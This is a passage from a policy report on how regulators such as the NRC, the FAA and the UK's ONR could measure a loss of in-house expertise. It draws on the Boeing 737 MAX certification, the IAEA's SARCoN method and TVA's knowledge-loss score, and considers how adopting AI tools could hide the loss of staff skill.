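When NRC reviewers find something unclear or doubtful in an application, they send the company a formal request for additional information. The NRC already reports on these requests alongside the timeliness of its licensing decisions, and this evidence could help measure a loss of expertise. The number alone is hard to interpret, because fewer questions could mean clearer applications, better-chosen questions or less attentive reviewers. It would be more useful to record how many questions led the company to correct its analysis or change its design. The table gives three invented results for a group of similar applications.

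| | Questions sent | Questions that led to a correction | Share that led to a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Later, if reviewers drop the unproductive questions | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Later, if reviewers ask less about everything | 40 | 12 | 30% |

In the second row, reviewers find as many problems while asking less than half as many questions, which is good evidence of greater efficiency. The third row is worrying but does not prove decline, because companies may have started to submit applications with fewer mistakes, perhaps with help from AI.

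Reviews may be faster because applications have improved or because the reviews have become weaker. To find out which, the agency could have a second team review a random sample of applications without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the second team found few important problems that the first had missed, the faster reviews would look sound. Repeating whole reviews would be expensive and would use specialists who are in short supply, but repeating only a sample of chapters, such as the analysis of one type of accident, would cost much less. The second team should review at least part of the sample without the AI tools, since two teams using the same software might overlook the same things.

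Known-answer tests would cost even less, and the NRC's archives are well suited to them because they contain old applications along with reviewers' questions and the corrections that followed. A tester could give an uncorrected chapter to engineers who had never worked on it and count how many of the known problems they found. Half the engineers could use the agency's AI tools and half could work without them. The agency could also plant mistakes in AI drafts, as Margondai and colleagues propose.

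Such a test needs a fair number of people. Suppose 40 reviewers each look for five known faults, giving 200 chances to find one, and they find 70 per cent in the first round and 60 per cent three years later. That ten-point drop is about twice the standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce), so it would probably be real. With only ten reviewers, the same drop would be about equal to the standard error and could easily be due to chance. Both calculations treat each fault as a separate trial, but some reviewers are consistently better than others, so the NRC would need somewhat more people or would have to test the same ones each time. For a specialism with two or three engineers, a percentage would mean little, but the agency could still check whether any of them recognised a particular serious fault.

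Faults in the reactors themselves would be the strongest evidence, but the agency might have approved several more reactors in the same way before anyone found the faults.

The NRC has no test scores from before the departures, but it could recover part of a baseline. Most of the staff who left have retired, many of them recently. Before former reviewers forget too much, the agency could pay a few dozen of them to take the same test as its current staff, and compare the results.

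## The Federal Aviation Administration and the share of work done in-house

The NRC may soon accept other departments' reactor tests in place of some of its own analysis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on outsiders far more heavily and for much longer. Employees of Boeing and other aircraft makers decide on the FAA's behalf whether most parts of their employers' designs meet the safety rules. Investigators have published figures for how much of this work the FAA kept in-house for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

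### How manufacturers' employees act for the FAA

An aircraft maker has to show that a new design complies with the rules, and someone acting for the FAA has to find that it does. US law allows the FAA to delegate that finding to qualified private individuals. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the arrangement changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, which delegates authority to a whole company. Boeing chooses, manages and pays its own delegates, who number about 1,500.

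The FAA was supposed to hand over well-understood, low-risk items to manufacturers and concentrate on new or safety-critical ones. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

The new system also reduced what FAA specialists heard from delegates. Boeing managers and advisers now acted as intermediaries, partly to limit the number of enquiries. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the arrangement. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that delegates had to try to solve difficulties inside Boeing first. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation. This saved the FAA's engineers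 time, but they heard about fewer difficult cases.

### Three ways to count the in-house share

The simplest method is to count the tasks the regulator keeps. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91, so the FAA's share had fallen from 68 to 13 per cent in about three years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans, which would make its starting share about 60 per cent. The two counts may be from different dates, but both reports found that the share fell as the project went on.

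A count of tasks gives a minor cabin fitting the same weight as the flight controls. Counting hours would measure effort better, but it requires records from both the FAA and Boeing. Suppose that 24 FAA engineers and 1,500 Boeing delegates each work 1,800 hours a year, and that the engineers spend all their time on certification. If the delegates spend half their time on certification, the FAA's engineers do about 3 per cent of the work. If the delegates spend a tenth of their time on it, the FAA's share is about 14 per cent. Head counts alone therefore cannot establish the FAA's share.

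The FAA's own planning tools would not have provided the missing figure. The agency uses a model to predict how many inspectors it needs. An audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the model counts the time inspectors spend overseeing delegates but not the work the delegates do (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021). An agency that plans this way can delegate more work, and its staffing figures will show only a little more time spent on supervision.

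The third method compares the number of delegates with the number of FAA staff who oversee them. Three official reviews counted the staff of the FAA's Boeing office in Seattle. The first row below comes from the international team, the second from the Inspector General's 2020 timeline of the certification, and the third from the Inspector General's 2021 report, which Gates (2021) describes in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

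| Date of review | All staff | Engineers | Boeing delegates per staff member | Boeing delegates per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 45 | 24 | 33 | 63 |
| June 2020 | 42 | 23 | 36 | 65 |
| February 2021 | 47 | 25 (including technical project managers) | 32 | 60 |

Only six of the 24 engineers in the 2019 count were senior, or one for every 250 delegates. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness work. The engineers had to make the findings the FAA had not delegated and also audit Boeing's delegates.

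These ratios suggest that the office was understaffed, but they do not show a loss of expertise. All three counts date from after the first crash, and without a comparable figure from 2005 or 2012, nobody can say whether the office had become weaker or had always been understaffed. The right ratio is also unclear. One engineer might be able to oversee 60 delegates who do routine work, but not 60 who are certifying a new kind of flight control.

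### MCAS through certification

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, but during flight testing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The software did not compare readings from several sensors, so a single faulty reading could set it off.

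Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but emphasized the engines and other changes more, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In 2013, a Boeing delegate approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing worried about the consequences of calling it a new function. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes from an older model were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not concentrate on it.

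The FAA at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated them to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe MCAS's extension to low speeds. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes that gave MCAS much more power to lower the nose.

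The FAA's test pilots knew about the change in the summer of 2016, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft were not told, according to Courthouse News. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its significance. The board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS, because the description of the software had been removed from the draft flight manual.

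The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Gates reports that the agency's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019. FAA staff then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it.

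### Whether a falling share would have given warning

The FAA's share of the work fell early enough to be a leading indicator, but a high level of delegation was normal. The FAA had handed over most of the tasks four months before it certified the aircraft and nearly two years before the first crash. The 87 per cent delegated for the 737 MAX is slightly lower than the 94 per cent that the four manufacturers reached in 2018, although the two figures may not count quite the same things. A warning threshold of 87 per cent would have flagged much of the industry.

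Comparing Boeing with other companies would have been more informative. The FAA had delegated the acceptance of certification plans in Boeing's case, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that this did not appear to be a widespread practice. The team had not examined other companies exhaustively, but an exception for the largest manufacturer would have been a good reason to ask questions.

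The total also does not show which tasks the regulator kept. Suppose a project has 100 tasks, and a mistake in any of ten of them could bring down the aircraft. A regulator that keeps 13 tasks could keep all ten dangerous ones and three others, or one dangerous task and 12 routine ones. Its in-house share is 13 per cent either way, but in the second case it has left nine of the ten dangerous tasks to the manufacturer. The decision to hand over the MCAS documents would have been a better warning than the fall in the total, provided that someone at the FAA had known that a mistake in MCAS could bring down the aircraft.

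An FAA engineer who had kept responsibility for MCAS and read the whole file might still have missed the problem. The international team concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from Boeing's documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The information was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of the hazard analysis, without the important assumptions behind it, and too late to influence the design.

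That engineer could have asked for more, however, and the team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team also suggested that the office's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough. If so, delegation removed a second check on MCAS and also left the FAA's engineers less able to recognise that it was needed. Withheld information and delegation both contributed, but the published evidence does not show how much each mattered.

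The mix of specialties on the staff also mattered. The danger of MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would recognise and respond to a fault, but the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. A count of all engineers would not show that gap.

The in-house share also does not show whether managers listen to their experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists on the Boeing 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a staff survey that ended in February 2020, one FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In the agency's certification service, 54 per cent of respondents thought the FAA did not delegate work appropriately. Only a quarter of the safety staff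 responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

In Boeing's own 2016 survey of its delegates, 39 per cent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The value of delegated work depends partly on whether delegates feel free to say no, so the FAA would need to track such survey results alongside the share of work it does in-house.

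Three FAA employees' unions gave a more direct warning in February 2017, a month before the certification, when they objected to a planned reorganisation of the certification service. They said it would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent, and that audits after the event were unlikely to catch unsafe features. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but they were right about the risk of relying on a profit-making company to check itself.

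The FAA could also have tested its engineers' understanding directly. Before handing over a safety document, it could have asked an engineer to write down what the system does, which sensors it depends on and what happens if a sensor fails. An engineer who could not answer would have had a good reason to keep the document.

### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. Manufacturers' engineers know their own aircraft in more detail than any regulator could, and the FAA would need a much larger staff to replace 1,500 of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved and supervises it properly.

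The safety record is the best evidence in delegation's favour. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. If delegation had badly weakened certification across the industry, one might expect more accidents. But weaker certification could take years to show up in the accident record, because aircraft fly for decades. Many of those in service during that period had been certified before the FAA fully introduced the company-wide system in 2009. The newer 787 was developed under that system, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires, though nobody died. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that delegation does not explain all of the problems with either the 787 or the 737 MAX.

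Keeping more work in-house can also leave a regulator with less time for more important work. The Inspector General found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight of delegates often identified minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of potential failures of critical systems. If the FAA had kept twice as many tasks with the same 24 engineers, it might have done all of them badly. The international team recommended that a shortage of experienced engineers should never determine which findings the FAA keeps, but it did not set a target for the FAA's share. The agency could measure the effect of shortages fairly easily by recording why it delegates each item. Ten items delegated because nobody was available, rather than because they were routine, would be an early sign of lost capacity.

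### What the FAA measured after the crashes

The FAA did more of the work in-house when it recertified the redesigned 737 MAX in November 2020. According to HSToday, the agency made the compliance findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing.

The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required an expert review of delegation at aircraft manufacturers. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The FAA accepted them all and is tracking their completion. Progress on these recommendations, like progress on GAO's recommendations on the federal workforce, does not measure expertise.

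An earlier law, from 2018, addressed expertise more directly by requiring GAO to report on the workforce and training needs of the FAA's safety organisation. GAO examined how far the organisation assesses competency gaps among its inspectors and engineers. Repeating such an assessment every few years with the same questions would give the FAA the baseline that the counts of its Boeing office lack.

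The DOT Inspector General made 14 further recommendations in a 2021 report, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The Inspector General's office still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, under which Boeing certified the 737 MAX. In the report, the Inspector General also doubted whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing.

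### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

Besides an approved design, each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and the FAA has recently let Boeing issue these certificates again. The agency took over all of them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's share of this work thus fell from all to about half to none in less than a year.

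This fall does not by itself suggest a loss of expertise, since the FAA made the decision after a trial and said that its inspectors and Boeing's were making similar findings. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. That is a sensible use of scarce inspectors if they are good at it, but the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) had found those processes ineffective. The staff counts from 2019 to 2021 cannot show whether the FAA now has enough experienced people for this work.

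The trial was also limited as evidence. The two teams checked different aircraft and found similar numbers of defects, which could mean that both were thorough or that both missed the same things. Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own.

A blind second check of the same aircraft, like the one the NRC could make of its reviews, would be a better test. Suppose the FAA's team finds 20 defects and Boeing's finds 18. If 15 appear on both lists, statisticians would estimate the total as 20 × 18 ÷ 15, or 24. Together the teams found 23 different defects, so they probably missed about one. If only nine appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 40, and the teams found 29 and missed about 11. The true total is higher than the estimate if both teams tend to overlook the same defects, but the method still gives a rough measure of each team's skill, and nobody has to plant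 faults in an aircraft.

### Critical functions and contract inventories

Federal policy on contractors deals more directly with how much ability an agency must keep. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), Policy Letter 11-01 from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, reserves "inherently governmental" functions, those most closely tied to the public interest, for federal employees. Contractors may do some of the work in "critical functions", which an agency needs to perform its mission and stay in control of it, but the agency must keep enough capable staff to control that work.

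Like the "intelligent customer" standard for nuclear sites, the policy concerns whether an agency can control the work, not what percentage it does itself. This makes it a better guide than a fixed in-house share, but harder to check. An agency that did 10 per cent of its analysis in-house could satisfy the policy if its remaining experts could judge the rest, while one that did 60 per cent could fail if none of its staff understood the most dangerous part.

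The policy is probably still in force. In a January 2026 brief, the Congressional Research Service (2026) used the procurement office's definition to explain what counts as inherently governmental work. That does not directly confirm that every part of the letter, including the part on critical functions, still applies.

Civilian agencies also compile yearly inventories of their service contracts, which record what they bought, what it cost and how much labour the contractors supplied. These inventories can help to show when an agency is handing its analysis to contractors. They would not show the FAA's reliance on Boeing, because Boeing pays the delegates and the FAA has no contract for their work to list.

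The inventories would also be a poor record of work passed to software. A software subscription might appear as a purchase of computer services, but with few or no hours of contractor labour. Suppose an agency needs 100 analyses a year, of which its staff do 60 and a contractor does 40. The agency then buys software that does all of the contractor's analyses and 30 of the staff's. The contractor disappears from the inventory, so the agency appears to do all of its analysis in-house, although its staff now do only 30 of the 100. As at the NRC, only a record of who or what did each analysis would show the staff's real share.

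## Nuclear safety rules that test whether an organisation can judge outside work

The share of work an agency does in-house shows how much it has outsourced, but not whether its own staff can judge the outsourced work. Britain's nuclear inspectors ask about that ability directly. A company that runs a nuclear site may pay outsiders to do safety work, even to write the safety case (the documented argument that the plant is safe), but it must remain an "intelligent customer" for that work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, expects the same of regulators.

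### The intelligent customer standard

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. Its guide NS-TAST-GD-049, ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), tells inspectors what to look for when a licensee, the company that holds the site licence, uses contractors. The licensee must still be able to:

- understand where and when it needs work done
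- specify the work and set suitable standards for it
- supervise and control the work
- review the result and decide whether to accept it.

If a contractor prepares a safety case, for example, the licensee has to make sure that the contractor has qualified people, follows a suitable method and uses the right data and assumptions. Its staff need to understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and lead in presenting the argument to the regulator. But ONR does not require them to know enough to carry out the detailed analysis themselves.

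That concession is the most debatable part of the standard. No plant could employ a leading specialist in everything, and checking a calculation takes less knowledge than producing one. But people may need to do some analysis themselves to stay good at checking it, as the international review of the Boeing 737 MAX suggested.

ONR accepts "embedded" contractors as well as employees in the intelligent customer role. These contractors go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks, although ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement. It is stricter about the companies that design new reactors, which it always treats as outside resources, even though a designer may at first know far more about the plant than the licensee does. ONR expects the licensee's own capability to grow, and the designer's role to shrink, as the project moves from design through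 construction to operation. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the regulator's share of the work shrank as the project progressed.

ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to events at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactor projects, the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

### What inspectors ask

Inspectors choose some of the work a licensee has contracted out. They ask how the licensee decided that it needed outside expertise, where the specification came from, and how the licensee assessed the technical quality of the bids, monitored the work and decided that the finished product was good enough. Inspectors also check that the licensee has formally appointed competent people to intelligent customer roles and has plans for long absences and departures, especially where only one person holds a role.

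Inspectors also look for unsafe or poor work by contractors and, if they find any, ask whether the licensee had identified the problem. This question is closer to a test than the others, because a contractor's fault that the licensee missed is direct evidence about the licensee's ability to judge contractors' work.

The result is an inspector's judgement, not a score, so it is difficult to compare one year with another. It also depends on the inspector's expertise. A licensee with good records and fluent managers could impress an inspector who did not know the subject well enough to question them further. ONR could make the results more comparable by asking a licensee the same questions about similar work every few years.

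### Justifying staff changes in advance

Condition 36 of the site licence requires the licensee to keep enough money and people to operate safely, and to control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety. The licensee starts from a "nuclear baseline", a record of the structure, posts and competences it needs. If it is considering contracting out a major part of its technical capability, the regulator, ONR, expects it to assess the effects fully, justify the plan and share it with ONR. The licensee's board should also challenge the plan.

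Suppose a licensee employs six accident analysts and wants to keep only two and have a contractor do most of the calculations. It would have to show that two people could still specify the calculations, supervise the contractor and review the results. It would also have to say what would happen if one of them resigned, how easily it could replace the contractor, and whether the two would still understand the plant's safety case after several years of mainly reading other people's work.

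This is a better safeguard than counting departures afterwards, because the company has to consider what it would lose while it can still change its plans. It works less well when people choose to leave, since nobody has to propose a resignation. The condition also applies to companies, not to government agencies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened deferred resignation to all its employees.

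### How regulators are supposed to assess themselves

The IAEA requires a regulator that takes outside advice to keep enough core competence to make informed decisions. The IAEA's 2013 report *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* explains how to meet its staffing standards. A regulator needs a process for developing and maintaining staff competence, and a plan stating how many people it needs and what they must know and be able to do.

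The IAEA says that a regulator using outside support should be able to specify the work, choose a suitable contractor, supervise the job and act if the contractor does badly. This list closely resembles ONR's. The IAEA adds that the regulator must interpret the results "in the context of regulatory control", which means deciding what they imply for a licence or an inspection.

The IAEA defines competence as the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs for a particular job, and sorts it into four "quadrants":

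1. The legal and organisational basis, such as regulations and the regulator's own policies.
2. Technical disciplines, from basic science to specialised fields such as accident analysis.
3. Regulatory practice, including reviewing safety cases, inspecting and enforcing.
4. Personal and behavioural competences, such as analytical thinking and communication.

The quadrants contain 18 areas in total. The model is useful because a technically excellent recruit from industry may never have inspected anything, and an experienced inspector may know little about a new type of reactor.

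### A SARCoN assessment, step by step

The IAEA's method for finding gaps is SARCoN (Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs), which includes software with a set of questions for each quadrant. *SARCoN Introduction and Methodology* (Jubin, 2011) describes a sequence that runs from the regulator's functions to its tasks, then to the skills those tasks need and the skills its staff have.

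Managers first choose a task. The IAEA lists nine of the 18 areas, including all three technical areas, as the main ones for judging whether a submitted document shows that a facility is safe. Managers then set the level the task requires. In a sample grid, Moracho Ramirez marks each combination of task and skill as basic, medium, high or not applicable. Medium is good enough for routine cases, and high for more sophisticated ones.

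Next, staff rate themselves and managers assess them, drawing on performance reviews. The table shows part of an invented assessment of an engineer who checks companies' analyses of pipe breaks.

| Competence | Required level | Engineer's rating | Manager's rating | Present level after discussion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of regulations and guides | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | None |
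| Accident analysis | High | High | Medium | Medium | One level |
| Recognising when a review needs more information | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | One level |
| Analytical thinking | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | None |

Managers then rank the gaps by their importance to the regulator's functions. They can train the engineer, give the difficult cases to a colleague, recruit someone or buy in help. If they buy in help, somebody else at the regulator must be able to judge the work. Repeating the assessment later would show whether the gap had closed.

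SARCoN can also combine the results for an office or a whole regulator, but the combined results may not show a loss of expertise. Suppose an office needs one person with a high level of expertise in accident analysis and has two. If one retires, the office loses half of its top expertise in that field, but SARCoN shows no gap until the second person leaves. For earlier warning, a regulator would need to track how many people it has at each level as well as whether it meets the minimum.

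Managers can also close a gap by lowering the required level, just as the US nuclear cleanup office could cut its vacancy rate by lowering its staffing target. A regulator should therefore keep a record of its old requirements and why it changed them.

### Peer-review missions

A regulator can invite outsiders to check its self-assessment. In the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service, a team that includes regulators from other countries compares the host's arrangements with IAEA safety standards. Countries can first assess themselves with SARIS, a software tool that the IAEA launched in 2013 and has since updated, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

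Visiting regulators may notice a weak answer that general auditors might miss, because they do the same job at home. But a competence plan and a completed gap analysis, like GAO's ratings, mainly show how well the host manages competence. Testing the host's reviewers on cases with known answers would show more about their skill. Even so, the IAEA's *SARCoN* page describes competent staff as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a competent regulator.

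### A score for knowledge that is about to leave

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government, had a nuclear workforce with an average age of almost 47 by the late 1990s. These workers retired at 55 on average. About 35 per cent retired within the next six years, and TVA expected another 35 per cent to become eligible to retire within five years, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006).

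In 2002 TVA introduced a process for deciding whose knowledge to save first. The agency published it for other nuclear companies in IAEA's *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006). Boyles (2006), in a talk with the same title, gives the formula:

total attrition factor = retirement factor × position-risk factor

Each factor runs from 1 to 5.

| Factor | Projected retirement | Knowledge and skills in the post |
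|---|---|---|
| 5 | Current or next fiscal year | Critical and unique; undocumented; takes 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Third fiscal year | Critical; some duplication elsewhere or some documentation; takes 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth fiscal year | Important but systematised; documented or shared by others on site; recruits can learn in 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth fiscal year | Set out in procedures or not critical to the mission; training takes less than a year |
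| 1 | Sixth fiscal year or later | Common; outside recruits readily available and in need of little training |

TVA bases the retirement factor on when employees say they expect to leave. It has asked them since 1999, and about 80 per cent complete the voluntary questionnaire, according to TVA. Where necessary, the company can estimate a date from age and length of service. Managers set the position-risk factor. The total determines what managers should do, and the last column below shows how many of the 25 possible pairs of factors fall into each band.

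| Total | Label | Action | Pairs of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act immediately; write a replacement plan with due dates | 3 |
| 16–19 | Priority | Plan the method and timing of replacement | 1 |
| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how to fill the post or get the work done | 6 |
| 1–9 | Important | Recognise what the post does and decide whether to replace it | 15 |

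Two hypothetical reviewers at a nuclear regulator illustrate the scoring. The first, a hydrologist, plans to retire next fiscal year. Nobody else there knows why several old groundwater models failed, the hydrologist has not written down the reasons, and a successor would need four years to learn the job. The score is 5 × 5 = 25, so the regulator should act at once. The second, a structural engineer aged 40, has equally rare knowledge but expects to stay another 20 years. The score is 1 × 5 = 5, in the lowest band.

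The engineer could still resign next month to join a reactor company. About a third of the people who recently left the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not retire. The IAEA's 2017 update, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, replaces the retirement factor with an "attrition" factor that also covers transfers and other expected departures. It also recommends a knowledge-retention plan for anyone who, like the engineer, has a position-risk factor of 5, whatever their total score.

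That rule also fixes a timing problem. If the engineer planned to retire in the fourth fiscal year, the score would be 3 × 5 = 15, and the manager would only have to look ahead. But a successor could need three to five years of training and experience, so the manager should already be looking for one.

After scoring the posts, TVA interviews the people whose knowledge is most at risk of being lost. It asks, for example, what they would tell a replacement if they had one day left. Managers then rate each piece of knowledge 1, 3 or 5 for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, and multiply the three ratings. The hydrologist's understanding of the failed models might score 125 (5 × 5 × 5), and knowing where to find the old files might score 9 (3 × 3 × 1). This gives the employer a list of what a departing employee knows, which the counts of federal departures did not provide.

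The score forecasts the loss of expertise but does not measure it afterwards. When the hydrologist retires, the score of 25 drops off the list, and the average falls from 15 for the two reviewers to 5 for the one who remains. A manager who watched the average would think the risk had fallen, when the regulator had just lost its only groundwater expert.

### Evidence that the methods work

There is good evidence that organisations use these methods. The IAEA reports that many nuclear plants have adopted the knowledge-loss score, and it presents case studies from the Czech Republic, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and Bulgaria. Eskom's *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024), from South Africa's state electricity company, contains a knowledge-loss risk matrix and a section on the risk of losing knowledge held by outside suppliers.

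Evidence that they preserve expertise is much weaker. Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues (2009) described the score in a journal article, but this was not an independent evaluation because Boyles had worked at TVA for 26 years. The IAEA suggests counting the programme as a success if an organisation fulfils more than 80 per cent of its retention plans, but an organisation could hold every planned interview and still have a successor who could not do the job. A more convincing test would be to give the successor a problem the departed expert had solved.

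The case for SARCoN rests largely on professional experience. The IAEA drew on senior experts and 20 regulators' answers to a questionnaire about good training practice to prepare the 2013 guidance. That is a sensible way to design a competence system, but it does not test whether the ratings predict how many faults a reviewer catches.

When officials from 27 countries met in Vienna in December 2018, only a few countries had national strategies for building regulatory competence, although many others had begun to write one, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says national strategies needed for regulatory competence*.

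Self-rating is probably SARCoN's weakest part. The IAEA defends it on the reasonable ground that employees know best what they have done, but they may not know how well they did it. A reviewer who missed an error may not know it was there. One of the competences in the IAEA's model is the ability to recognise one's own strengths and weaknesses, and staff who lack it will rate their other competences unreliably. Staff may also rate themselves higher if they think a low rating could hurt their chances of promotion, or lower if it could get them a training course.

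A manager's rating helps only if the manager can judge the work. If the office has lost its senior accident analysts, the person assessing the remaining engineers may know less about the subject than they do. The IAEA also warns that TVA's managers tend to describe their best performers as having unique and critical knowledge, and recommends that the management team review the ratings together. Neither method includes an objective check on the skill itself, but a regulator could add one by testing a sample of staff and comparing their results with their ratings.

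### When the supplier is an AI system

ONR defines a contractor as an organisation or person that supplies a product or service under a commercial contract. Its guide does not mention AI, but a company that sold an AI tool to a licensee would probably meet the definition, and the licensee would then need to be an intelligent customer for the tool. The software itself would not be a contractor, and some of ONR's tests assume that people do the work.

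The questions about the result carry over most easily, because a reviewer can ask whether an accident analysis uses the right data, assumptions and method whether a person or software produced it. Checking the supplier's competence is harder. ONR expects contractors to be as well qualified and experienced as the licensee's own staff would be in the same role, but software has no qualifications or career to check. The licensee could instead test the software on past cases with known faults, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

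Supervision also becomes harder as output grows. A reviewer who needs two days to check an analysis properly and works 200 days a year can keep up with a contractor who delivers 100 analyses a year. If software delivers 400, the reviewer can check only a quarter of them. ONR allows licensees to adjust their oversight to the risk, so the reviewer could concentrate on the most important analyses, but only if someone can tell which those are. If the software makes that selection too, the licensee has begun to give up the first ability on ONR's list, knowing where it needs work done.

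A licensee that cannot do a detailed analysis can usually find a contractor who can. If contractors also come to depend on AI, fewer people anywhere may have done such an analysis unaided, and the licensee may have trouble recruiting new reviewers. ONR already expects a licensee to consider how scarce a supplier's skills are and what it would do if the contract ended. The licensee should also ask whether its staff could carry on without an AI tool, and for how long.

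The Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide for the British industry, includes a step for defining an organisation's core and outsourced capabilities. At that step, an operator could list the analyses it gives to AI and name the people able to judge them.

SARCoN and TVA's score need more care because both could show an improvement when an agency starts using AI. A manager might lower the required level in accident analysis from high to medium because software now does the difficult calculations. The engineer in the earlier table would then have no gap in that subject, despite having learned nothing. A manager might also cut the hydrologist's position-risk factor from 5 to 2 because a recruit could learn to run the groundwater software in a few months. The score would fall from 25 to 10, and the hydrologist would no longer be a high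 priority. Boyles even lists "smart" tools among the ways to reduce the effects of losing knowledge.

Such a tool may reduce the risk to routine work. But if only the hydrologist can tell when the software is wrong, the regulator needs the hydrologist's knowledge more than before. The regulator should rate the ability to check the software's results separately from the ability to operate it. The IAEA lists technological development among the changes that should lead senior managers to review how they manage competence. A regulator therefore has grounds to repeat the whole assessment when it adopts an AI tool, preferably while its staff can still do the work without it.

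## Repeat inspections of US nursing homes

SARCoN and TVA's score both depend on what managers and staff think of their own and each other's skill. State inspectors examine every American nursing home, and the federal government checks their skill by having its own team inspect a sample of the same homes some weeks later and compare the findings.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees public health insurance for older, disabled and poor Americans, sets standards for nursing homes and contracts with state agencies to inspect them. The country's roughly 15,000 homes have about 1.2 million residents. A state team, usually of nurses, social workers, dieticians or other specialists, must visit each home at least once every 15 months. The team checks the care of a sample of residents against about 200 standards and grades each fault by how many people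 it affects and how much harm it does. GAO calls a fault serious if it has harmed a resident or puts residents in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

### How a re-inspection works

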